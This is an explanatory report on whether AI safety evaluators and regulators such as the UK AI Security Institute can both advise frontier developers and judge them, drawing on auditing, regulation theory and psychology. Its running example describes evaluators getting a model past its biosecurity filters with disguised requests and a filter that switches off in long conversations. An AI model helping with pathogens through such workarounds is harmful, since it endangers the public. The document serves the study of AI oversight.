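# Can AI safety evaluators both advise developers and judge them?

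## What advising and judging mean, and who does both in AI

An AI safety evaluator is a body outside a developer that tests the developer's AI systems or assesses its safety practices. Evaluators include government institutes, regulators and private organisations. Many of them advise a developer on how to make its system safer and also report on, certify or enforce against the same developer. Whether one body can both advise and judge well is an old question in financial auditing and drug regulation. It arose for advanced AI in 2023, when governments began to set up institutes to test the most capable models, known as frontier models.

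In a typical case, a developer gives an evaluator access to a model some weeks before release. The evaluator's staff ask the model for help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and find that disguising the request in a certain way gets it past the model's filters. They tell the developer, and suggest a second filter that checks the model's answers as well as the user's questions. After the developer builds it, the evaluators repeat their attacks, most of which now fail, and then tell the public or a regulator how safe the model is. Their verdict now covers a filter they proposed, so if that filter has a flaw, they have to report a failure of their own idea.

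The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, routinely does all the work that leads up to a verdict on a model. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Computer Weekly that this means "working directly with developers to test leading systems, find vulnerabilities and fix them". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme that tests models in stages. Automated question sets come first and take one to two weeks, including the write-up. If a result is surprising, staff move on to attacks tailored to the model and some red-teaming, in which specialists try by hand to get harmful help from it. The most intensive stage can last several weeks and may include trials that compare people using the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. Deeper testing teaches staff more about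 how the model fails, and that knowledge is equally useful for fixing the model and for judging it.

### Advice, judgement and enforcement

In this report, advice means guidance to a particular developer on how to make its system or practices safer, or how to bring them within the rules. A public handbook does not count, because it does not tie its writers to any developer's design. A judgement is a finding that others act on. Customers may use it to decide whether to buy, insurers to set a premium, and ministers to decide whether to step in. It may be a published verdict, a certificate, a licence, an order or a fine. Enforcement, the use of legal power to compel, restrict or punish, is the strongest form of judgement.

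A body has a dual role when it both advises a developer and judges it on the same matter. An institute that helps one company with its defences against biological misuse, and later rates another company's computer security, does not have a dual role because it has not judged its own advice.

Advising and judging both come in degrees, which the table below arranges on two separate scales. A body can be at any level on either scale, so entries in the same row do not necessarily go together.

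| Rung | Involvement in the developer's work | Consequence of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting a flaw | Private report |
| 2 | Explaining a standard | Published finding |
| 3 | Proposing a repair | Certificate |
| 4 | Designing the safeguard together | Power to block or fine |

Forms of advice differ first in how much they involve the evaluator in the developer's work. An evaluator who reports that disguised questions get through the filter has contributed nothing to the system and leaves the repair to the developer. An evaluator who explains a standard is a little more involved, because they have told the developer what would be good enough and may find it awkward to be stricter later. If the evaluator proposes a repair, part of what is being tested is the evaluator's own idea. The evaluator is most involved when the two sides design the safeguard together. The evaluator's staff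 then help decide on compromises, such as how many harmless questions the filter may block to catch a harmful one, so any verdict on the safeguard is also a verdict on those choices.

The second ladder ranks findings by their consequences. The developer is free to ignore a private report. Such a report is hardly a judgement until the evaluator also sends it to a minister or a regulator. Publication lets customers, investors and journalists act on the finding, so the developer starts to care about the wording. People rely on a certificate without looking at the tests behind it. An evaluator with the power to block or fine decides the outcome itself.

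The conflict between advising and judging grows as an evaluator becomes more involved in a developer's work and its findings carry greater consequences. Either one alone does little harm. A consultant may design all of a client's safeguards, but if it reports to nobody else, a flattering assessment mainly hurts the client who paid for it. An inspector can fine a factory for a faulty guard rail without any conflict if they had no part in making the rail. Involvement gives the evaluator a stake in a good result, and greater consequences mean more people suffer if that stake biases the finding. Consequences also change how the developer behaves. A company has little reason to pressure the writer of a private memo, but good reason to pressure or hide things from someone who can stop a launch.

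### Five threats to independence

Accountants have established terms for this problem, because audit firms have long sold advice to companies whose accounts they also check. The profession's international code of ethics, maintained by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, lists five threats to objectivity, all of which also apply to AI.

Self-interest is the most obvious threat to an auditor's impartiality. An auditor who stands to gain or lose by a finding may shade it, and a private evaluator that depends on developers' fees has such a stake. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for an urgent look at ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.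 A public institute can have a non-financial interest too, because without a legal right to see models, it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next one.

The self-review threat is the risk that a judge is lenient toward work it helped shape. This is the threat in the pathogen case, and it can arise without money or bad faith. People who propose a fix have usually convinced themselves that it works, and they tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they proposed it.

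An auditor who argues a client's case too strongly poses an advocacy threat. An AI evaluator would pose the same threat if it helped a developer write its safety argument and then defended that argument before a regulator. Public bodies face a version of this threat when their government has an interest in the technology's success. The British department that houses AISI also leads efforts to get the civil service to use AI, which gives the department a reason to want reassuring findings. This arrangement is not evidence that anyone has softened a report.

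Familiarity means a relationship so long or so close that the auditor becomes too trusting. Jade Leung, who became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI) in September 2026, earlier led the governance team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI says it has also had a chief scientist and a research director who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A testing body would probably struggle to do without such people, because much of the expertise is at the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. Placing evaluators inside the companies would instead bring the two groups closer. Andy Burnham, the UK's Prime Minister, raised that possibility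 on 30 November 2026, when he told a committee of MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risk, according to the transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). An embedded expert would see more than a visitor does, but would also mix more with the people under examination.

Intimidation is pressure, real or perceived, that deters an auditor from making an honest finding. A clear example in AI would be a developer threatening to withhold its next model after an unflattering report. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a related case from September 2026, when the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed only after 17 days. The case is an imperfect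 example of intimidation because the pressure came from a foreign government and, by that account, concerned who tested first, not what AISI should find. It does show how quickly an evaluator without legal powers can lose access to the models it evaluates.

Capture is broader than any of the five. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees, through interest, habit or a shared outlook. This can happen even if it has never advised anyone.

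### Who stands where

AISI began in November 2023 with a remit that excluded most forms of judging. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its functions as testing advanced systems, doing basic research and passing information between companies and governments. The department stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, later wrote in its early lessons that the science was too young for its evaluations to work as certificates. In the same passage it claimed both roles, judging as an independent check on companies' claims and advising as a "constructive partner" whose feedback on particular attacks helps developers strengthen their safeguards.

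On 22 July 2026, responsibility for AISI moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moved with it, and the old department's functions went to several others, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

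The move brought no new legal powers. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Changing that would take legislation. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. They counted ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. AISI is therefore on the third rung of involvement (proposing repairs) and at most the second rung of consequence.

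AISI may soon become more entangled with the developers it tests. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced on 30 November that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion, and offered developers help with independent evaluation. A body that drafts a standard, explains it to a company and then tests the company's model is more entangled with that company than one that only tests, even if it still cannot fine anybody.

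The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. Developers work with it voluntarily. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists pre-release testing by the centre among the steps frontier developers have already taken, so the centre has at least the lowest level of involvement with them. Its role as a judge has shrunk. It used to publish reports on how safely certain systems performed, but it had stopped by August 2026, when members of Congress began to ask why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff now also report informally to a White House office. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency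 plays a vital role* had urged Congress to give the centre a permanent basis in statute, with nonpartisan technical staff.

The EU AI Office stands much higher on the second ladder, on the fourth rung of consequence. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office also oversaw the drafting of a Code of Practice that helps developers meet their duties under the Act, and the Commission has encouraged developers to cooperate informally with the Office while training a model. This puts the Office on at least the second rung of involvement.

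National authorities in the EU come closest to having both roles by design, because the AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision and guidance, sometimes with relief from some rules. The authority helps the firm identify risks and meet the Act's requirements, but it can also suspend the testing. If the authority also polices the market, it may later have to decide whether to fine a firm it guided.

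Private evaluators vary most. METR is a non-profit, while Apollo Research and Faculty AI are firms. None has legal power over a developer, and what each may see and publish depends largely on its contract. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. In Burnham's session with MPs, Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the business committee, said that the developer Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that one evaluator published. A private evaluator may therefore plan to publish its findings but end up with something closer to a private report.

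Brundage and colleagues want some of these bodies to become third-party auditors, meaning private organisations, independent of the developer, that check its claims and practices against a standard. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet has the technical means to do. Audit reports would contain recommendations as well as conclusions, so even a strict auditor would give some advice. The practical question is how far an auditor may go in giving it.

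### Three positions

Some people want one body to do both jobs. In a briefing on its website, the campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. Since AISI already helps developers with repairs, it would then be heavily involved in both advising and judging unless it gave up that work. Others want separate bodies. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute proposes making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, with no role in regulation. A middle position keeps both jobs in one organisation but separates advisers from judges with a rule called a firewall. The rule may require them to be different people, stop them from sharing certain information, or leave the final decision to someone who took no part in the advice.

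Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for having one body do both is strongest if evaluators learn things by advising that they could not learn by demanding information as judges. Whether the roles should be split depends on whether evaluators judge developers more leniently after advising them, and the answer may differ between auditors who sell their advice and public regulators, who have no fee to lose. Another question is whether a regulator that has told a developer its safeguard is good enough can legally punish the developer over that safeguard later. The middle position, one body with firewalls between its advisers and its judges, requires firewalls that hold even when a launch date is close and the two groups work near each other. Full separation requires two sets of experts and two sets of secure access to unreleased models, and the AI field may not have enough of either.

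## The case for one body that does both

Supporters of a combined body argue that working with a developer helps an evaluator judge it, and that having power over the developer helps the evaluator advise it. A developer knows far more about its model than any overseer does, and much of that knowledge comes out only when the two work on a problem together. An evaluator who has that knowledge will judge the model more accurately. Supporters add that early advice prevents harm that later penalties can't undo, and that AI has too few experts to staff two bodies well.

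### What the developer knows

After months of training a model, a developer has the logs, failed experiments and internal test results, and its engineers know which instructions and tools get the best work out of the model. An outside evaluator may have only a few weeks. This difference matters most when a test finds nothing. If a model fails when evaluators ask it to plan a cyberattack, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators did not know how to draw it out. The AI Security Institute tries to rule out the second explanation by rewording its prompts, training the model further on similar tasks and connecting it to other software. In its early lessons, written before February 2025, it admitted that it was still far from finding the most a determined user could achieve. An engineer who built the model may know at once what the evaluators have missed.

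Critics can point out that governments also know things that developers do not. OpenAI's blueprint says the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that "no private company can replicate", though OpenAI has an interest in a cooperative relationship with its overseers. Supporters can accept this point and argue that it supports combining the two roles. If the developer knows how the model behaves and the government knows how an attacker would use it, neither can assess the danger alone. When government staff tell a developer which of its model's failures would most help a real attacker, they are already giving advice.

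A legal power to demand documents, which the European Commission already has, would narrow the gap without any advising. But the overseer can only get what it thinks to ask for and what somebody has written down. In the pathogen case, an engineer fitting the second filter with the evaluators might mention that the first one switches off in very long conversations because it made the model too slow. If nobody at the company had thought of this as a safety matter, a request for safety documents would not have turned it up.

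However, the engineer may have spoken freely because the visitors could not punish anyone. If they could fine the company, its lawyers would probably sit in on the next meeting. This is a serious problem for the combined view. Its supporters answer that power can also encourage candour, if the regulator reliably helps with faults that companies disclose and punishes those they hide. They add that a company can simply shut out an adviser who has no power. The first argument depends on the regulator having a reputation for keeping its side of the bargain, which a new AI regulator would lack at first. Drug companies provide some evidence on how such bargains work, because they often consult their regulator years before they apply for approval.

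Supporters also claim that someone who has helped to build a safeguard knows where to attack it. Evaluators who know that a safeguard weakens in long conversations will test it there, while a newcomer might spend the whole testing period on short ones and pass the model. Critics reply that the adviser could write down the weakness for a separate judge, who would bring fresh ideas and have no stake in the repair. But written notes leave out a lot, such as which attacks nearly worked or how unsure an engineer sounded, and a newcomer may have only days before launch to absorb them. The judge could learn most of what is missing by talking to the adviser, so this is a better reason to let them talk than to make them the same person.

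### Advice before harm

A penalty comes after the event, and some harms that AI could cause are permanent. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and a later order to withdraw the model won't recover those copies.

Fines may also be too small to deter. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU's AI Act caps the fine at 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected cost of breaking the rule is €60 million, and launching a month ahead of a rival could easily be worth more. Advice avoids this problem when the developer would have wanted the safer design anyway but had not thought of it.

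Supporters of the combined view argue that some choices are hard to reverse by the time a finished model reaches the judge, such as how much dangerous biology the training data contained. A judge who gives no advice can still refuse to approve the model before launch, but retraining could take months, and the company will press hardest for approval when it has already spent the money. An adviser present during training could have raised the problem when it was easier to fix. A published standard could do the same for familiar risks, but it would not cover a failure that had only just appeared.

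The remaining premise is that specialist staff are scarce. Suppose a country has twelve specialists who can attack a model's defences against biological misuse. One body can send all twelve to whichever developer is about to launch. If they were split evenly between two bodies, the six judges would have to begin by relearning what the six advisers already knew. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, and suggests that at this scale government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. That supports public testing whether or not the testers also advise, but having so few developers also makes a combined body more practical, because one team can get to know all five.

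Critics see the shortage as a reason to train more people. They also warn that if every specialist works for one body, nobody outside it will have the skill to notice its mistakes. Supporters can accept both points for the long run and still argue that the next few models will arrive before the new specialists finish training. The shortage therefore supports having a combined body for some years, but not making it permanent.

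### Responsive regulation

The theory of responsive regulation explains why an adviser might also need the power to punish. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set it out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They wanted to settle a long dispute over whether regulators should punish firms that break rules or persuade them to comply.

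Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator should do both, starting with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then seeks a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base and very few should reach the tip. Persuasion comes first because it takes few resources and because many firms want to do the right thing, or at least want others to think so. Opening with a fine can turn such firms into opponents, but less scrupulous firms can take advantage of a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion.

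Part of the reasoning comes from game theory, and builds on work by the political scientist John Scholz. A developer that hides a fault makes a one-time gain, *g*, perhaps from an earlier launch. If the regulator finds out, it switches to strict supervision, which costs the developer *h* on every later release. Let *d* be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the developer cares about each release compared with the one before it. In a simplified version of the game, honesty pays when

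*g* < *h* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If *g* is 5 and *h* is 2, honesty is the developer's better choice only when *d* is above about 0.71, meaning that it cares about its next release at least 71% as much as about the present one. A company that expects its next model to decide the race may care much less than that about what comes after. If the regulator can block releases and *h* rises to 10, *d* only has to exceed one third. But if the developer sees only an even chance that anyone will impose the milder sanction, *h* effectively falls from 2 to 1, and *d* must exceed 0.83. The same friendly conversation is therefore more likely to work when the developer believes a sanction will follow if it fails.

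Some American campaigners have reached a similar conclusion without using the theory. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter telling Senate leaders that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The signatories wanted government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits. They did not ask for the auditors to give advice, so the letter supports only the upper part of the pyramid.

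Ayres and Braithwaite also thought a regulator needs the smaller penalties in the middle of the pyramid. A regulator whose only sanction is to close the firm will rarely dare to use it, and the firm will know that. A range of smaller penalties makes the regulator's threats believable.

A regulator with every power on the pyramid could end up using all of them in the pathogen case. Its staff begin by suggesting the second filter. Most developers would build it, and the case would end there. This company refuses, because the filter would slow the model down and a rival is about to launch. The regulator sends a formal warning that names the attacks the model must withstand and sets a deadline. The company misses the deadline, so the regulator fines it and publishes the reasons. The company releases the model anyway. The regulator orders it to restrict the model's answers about dangerous biology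 to verified researchers. If the company ignores that order too, the regulator takes the whole model off the market, and may finally revoke the company's licence to train new ones. If at any point the company builds the filter and it works, the staff go back to giving advice.

What the staff learned while advising the company helps them at every later step. They can name the right attacks in the warning because they have already run them. They can restrict only the model's answers on biology because they know where the fault lies. A regulator that had never worked with the company might have to choose between doing nothing and banning the model outright.

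The case also exposes a weakness in the theory. The company released a faulty model while the regulator was still escalating, and a single successful attacker could have done irreversible damage in that time. In later work Braithwaite treated starting with persuasion as a presumption that a grave enough danger can override. For the worst AI risks, a regulator would probably have to hold back the release first and persuade the developer afterwards.

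Critics of the combined view also reply that a different body can impose the sanction. Police officers, for example, do not sentence the people they warn. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would divide the roles in this way. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, while the federal centre that tests models sits in the Commerce Department. Supporters answer that a second agency has to learn the case before it acts, and that each extra step makes a sanction seem less likely to the developer. How much this matters depends on speed and trust between the agencies. If the testers could trigger an order within hours, the pyramid would work about as well with two bodies as with one.

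Ayres and Braithwaite knew that friendly, repeated dealings also make it easier for a firm to capture its regulator. They proposed that a public-interest group should see everything the regulator sees, have a seat in its talks with the firm, and have the same right to prosecute if the regulator fails to. This would be harder in AI than in most industries, because the information would include working methods for getting dangerous help from a model. A combined AI regulator would need groups that it could trust with such secrets and that were still willing to criticise it in public.

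### Proposals for AI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) claims both roles but has only the powers at the bottom of the pyramid. It wrote in its early lessons that outside evaluations will often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and have no conflicts of interest. Critics would say that its wish to be a "constructive partner" to developers creates such a conflict. The tension is mild while AISI neither certifies nor blocks anything, but it would grow if Parliament gave AISI those powers.

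ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* asks for this. Under the campaign group's plan, AISI would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and would have to submit a plan for reducing risks that includes a way to shut the model down. Large data centres would need another, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need the third, which would be approved automatically if they do not make the model significantly more capable. A new AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. ControlAI wrote the plan when AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and proposed keeping the regulator there, so the plan would need revising now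 that AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office.

ControlAI wants a regulator with enforcement powers because company commitments are voluntary and, in its view, the risks include human extinction. Its proposal relies less on persuasion than responsive regulation recommends. It would ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems, and a flat ban leaves a regulator little room for persuasion. Advice would matter more in licensing, where a developer has to show that its plan is good enough and will ask what "good enough" means.

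In the United States, the closest proposal to a combined body is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. It is not law, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

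On that description, the evaluators would be testers, and advice is no part of their stated job, but they would probably give some anyway. An official who works in a developer's office every day and finds a fault will soon be asked how to fix it, and refusing to answer would waste much of the benefit of being there. The sponsors stress the checking. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes", and Jacobs points to its civil penalties and its emergency power to stop dangerous models.

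Two rival bills would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, so he shares the SAFE sponsors' wish for close access. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, the people closest to the model would not work for the regulator, which puts the bills closer to the case for separation.

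Earlier American drafts combined guidance and testing but were less clear about sanctions. According to Hujber, the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have had the Commerce centre write voluntary guidelines, identify good practice and evaluate AI systems. A 2025 Senate bill, described in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, would have given developers the results of government tests as feedback and used those results to design a permanent evaluation system. By September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

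Even mandatory testing can leave an evaluator with little to back up its advice. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework under which developers would have to submit models to the Commerce centre before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre were understaffed, a developer that disliked its advice could wait for the deadline to pass.

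The SAFE AI Act would at first have the opposite problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Until then, the government could stop a model in an emergency but would lack most of the smaller steps that Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needs to make its threats believable.

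## The case for separate advisers and judges

People who want separate bodies have two different worries. The first is that an evaluator who has advised a developer may go easy on its product, because faulting the product would also mean faulting the advice. The second is that a developer may stop confiding in an evaluator that can punish it. People often conflate these worries because both lead to the same proposal. The Tony Blair Institute does so when it warns that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a "trusted, independent technical body". AISI could have one of these qualities without the other. It needs trust so that developers will talk to it, and independence so that everyone else can believe its reports.

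The two worries also call for different rules on whether the adviser may share its notes with the judge. If the danger is bias, the adviser can share all of them, as long as the judge decides alone. But if the danger is that developers will withhold information, the notes have to stay private, because otherwise developers will be as guarded with the adviser as with the judge. A law that set up two bodies would still have to choose between these rules.

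### How advice can bias a judge

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and colleagues, 2006) argues that compromised auditors are usually biased without intending to be, rather than knowingly signing false accounts. An auditor with a reason to want a good result gives more weight to favourable evidence, scrutinises the rest more closely, and sincerely reaches the convenient conclusion. Each small concession makes the next one easier, a process the paper calls moral seduction. Threats of punishment do little to stop it, because auditors who believe they are impartial see nothing to correct.

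In the pathogen case, suppose the evaluators repeat their attacks after the developer installs the second filter, and six of 200 attempts still get through. Somebody has to decide whether those six answers would help an attacker or are too vague to matter, and the person who proposed the filter can find honest reasons to call them vague.

Much of this bias seems to arise while people are reading the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident. One played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a payment. When the players knew their roles before reading the papers, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. This result is a reason to bring in a judge who has no repair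 to defend when first seeing the test results.

In a related habit that psychologists call escalation of commitment, people put more into a course of action because they chose it earlier. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students divided research money between two parts of a company and then learned that the part they had favoured was doing badly. They gave that part about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students who believed a predecessor had made the first choice gave it about $9 million.

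Evidence from real workplaces is closer to what an evaluator does. F. David Schoorman's *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (1988) examined the ratings of 354 clerical workers in a large public organisation. Compared with supervisors who had played no part in hiring a worker, those who had backed the hiring gave higher ratings, and those who had opposed it but been overruled gave lower ones. Advice can therefore bias a judge in either direction. If a developer rejects an evaluator's suggested filter, for example, the evaluator might judge the alternative too harshly.

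Replacing the person who made a decision seems to make its bad results more likely to be reported. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that they recognised more bad loans after senior managers left. The new managers had not made those loans, but they also had a selfish reason to write them off quickly, since the losses would count against their predecessors. A new judge may likewise be free of the adviser's bias and still gain from making the adviser look careless.

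None of these people were testing AI, and testers may be less prone to the problem than supervisors or bankers. Red-teamers win respect from colleagues by breaking things, and their results are often counts, which leave less room for leniency than a staff appraisal does. But an evaluator still chooses which attacks to run and when to stop, and a published count doesn't show which attacks nobody tried. The US Congress acted on the same worry about accountants in 2002, when it barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

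### Two economic models

Economists have found reasons to divide the work even when everyone reasons clearly. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why courts hear two opposing lawyers when one neutral investigator could look for evidence on both sides. In their explanation, an employer usually cannot see how hard an investigator has searched, so it rewards the investigator according to the decision that follows.

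Suppose a minister will approve a launch if the evidence favours it, block it if the evidence is against it, and otherwise order a delay. An investigator has found good evidence that a safeguard works. If she then finds equally good evidence that it fails, the two cancel out, and the minister orders the same delay as if she had found nothing. If she is rewarded only when the minister approves or blocks the launch, she has a reason to stop looking after the first finding. Two investigators, one rewarded when the launch goes ahead and the other when it does not, both keep searching. An adviser who wants the repaired model to pass and a judge who is looking for failures would be in a similar position.

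The model works only if the employer cannot pay directly for evidence. But many software companies pay outsiders for each security flaw they can demonstrate, and an evaluator paid this way would have a reason to keep looking after finding good news. Advocates also tend to hide whatever hurts their own side. This does limited damage in court, where the other lawyer can often find the same facts, but it could do a lot of damage in AI evaluation if the adviser had months with the AI model and the judge had a week.

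*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, considers regulators who might keep quiet about what they know of a firm in return for favours. In AI, the favour could be a well-paid job or early access to the next model. A single regulator who knows everything about the firm also knows how much silence is worth to it, and can demand a favour worth that much. To keep that regulator honest, the government has to offer a reward worth at least as much.

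If two regulators each have only part of the information about a firm, neither can tell how much the firm would gain from a corrupt deal, because that depends on what the other has found. A regulator who asks the firm for too much may get nothing. This makes such deals harder to strike, so the government can spend less on preventing them.

This protection comes from letting each regulator know only part of the facts. The strongest reason for combining advice and judgement was that a single team could know the whole AI model, and Laffont and Martimort's arrangement loses some of that knowledge. If the regulators pool their information to regain it, the firm can again bargain with people who know the full value of their silence. Neither regulator in the arrangement advises the firm, so Laffont and Martimort's analysis supports having more than one body examine a developer but gives no particular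 reason to make one of them an adviser.

### Why a developer may keep quiet

In a well-known example from American aviation, people refused to confide in their regulator. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a scheme for reporting near misses and other hazards, but pilots distrusted it. The next year the FAA handed the scheme to the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names from the reports before anyone else sees them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

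This would be hard to copy in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an anonymous report could come from almost anyone. There are only about five frontier developers, so a description of a fault in a new model would often identify the company. The waiver may be easier to copy than the anonymity, and a regulator could offer one without a second body's help.

AISI's defenders in government describe its work in ways that fit the worry about silence. Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in March 2026 that "close collaboration with industry enables information-sharing", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed a large number of weaknesses before release. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, he wrote that AISI had tested more than 30 models by late April.

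These answers show that developers will let a body without powers test their models. They are weaker evidence that developers will tell it about faults, because by Narayan's account AISI's own tests found the weaknesses. A regulator with a legal right to test the same models might have found them too. The worry that developers will stay silent matters most for faults that testing would miss, such as the first filter switching off in long conversations, which the evaluators learned about only because an engineer mentioned it.

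The Tony Blair Institute offers the National Data Guardian as a model for AISI. The guardian advises on the use of patients' data in health and social care in England, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. A hospital can therefore ask the guardian for help without going to the body that might fine it. But frontier developers, unlike hospitals, are racing one another to launch products, so a developer that finds a fault a week before release has more to lose by disclosing it.

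Separate bodies also talk to each other. The institute wants AISI to have a mandate to share relevant information with other regulators, partly so that they can hold developers to their safety commitments. In February 2026 a minister told a parliamentary committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about how Ofcom uses its powers, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The minister did not suggest that AISI passes on developers' secrets, but a developer's lawyers would still want to know what stops it from doing so.

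As a compromise, the adviser could keep a reported fault confidential for, say, 30 days and tell the regulator only if the developer had not fixed it by then. An honest developer would have little to fear from that rule. But 30 days might be far too long for a fault that could help someone start an epidemic, so the rule would need an exception for urgent dangers. Developers would then worry about how broadly the adviser might interpret that exception.

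### Weighing information against bias

An adviser's bias can outweigh its better information, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 models are judged and 200 are unsafe. A separate judge catches 80% of the unsafe models, or 160. An adviser who also judges knows the models better and detects 90%, or 180, but drops a third of those findings, perhaps by deciding that they are too minor to matter, and so reports only 120. Both wrongly fail 5% of the safe models.

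| Outcome for 1,000 models | Separate judge | Adviser who also judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models detected | 160 | 180 |
| Unsafe models failed | 160 | 120 |
| Unsafe models passed | 40 | 80 |
| Safe models passed | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe share of all models passed | 5% | 9.5% |

The adviser detects 20 more unsafe models than the separate judge but also passes twice as many unsafe ones. Someone who buys a model the adviser passed is nearly twice as likely to get an unsafe one as someone who buys a model the judge passed.

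If the adviser detects a share *d* of unsafe models and the separate judge catches a share *s*, the two do equally well when the adviser drops a share *b* of its findings, where

*b* = 1 − *s* / *d*.

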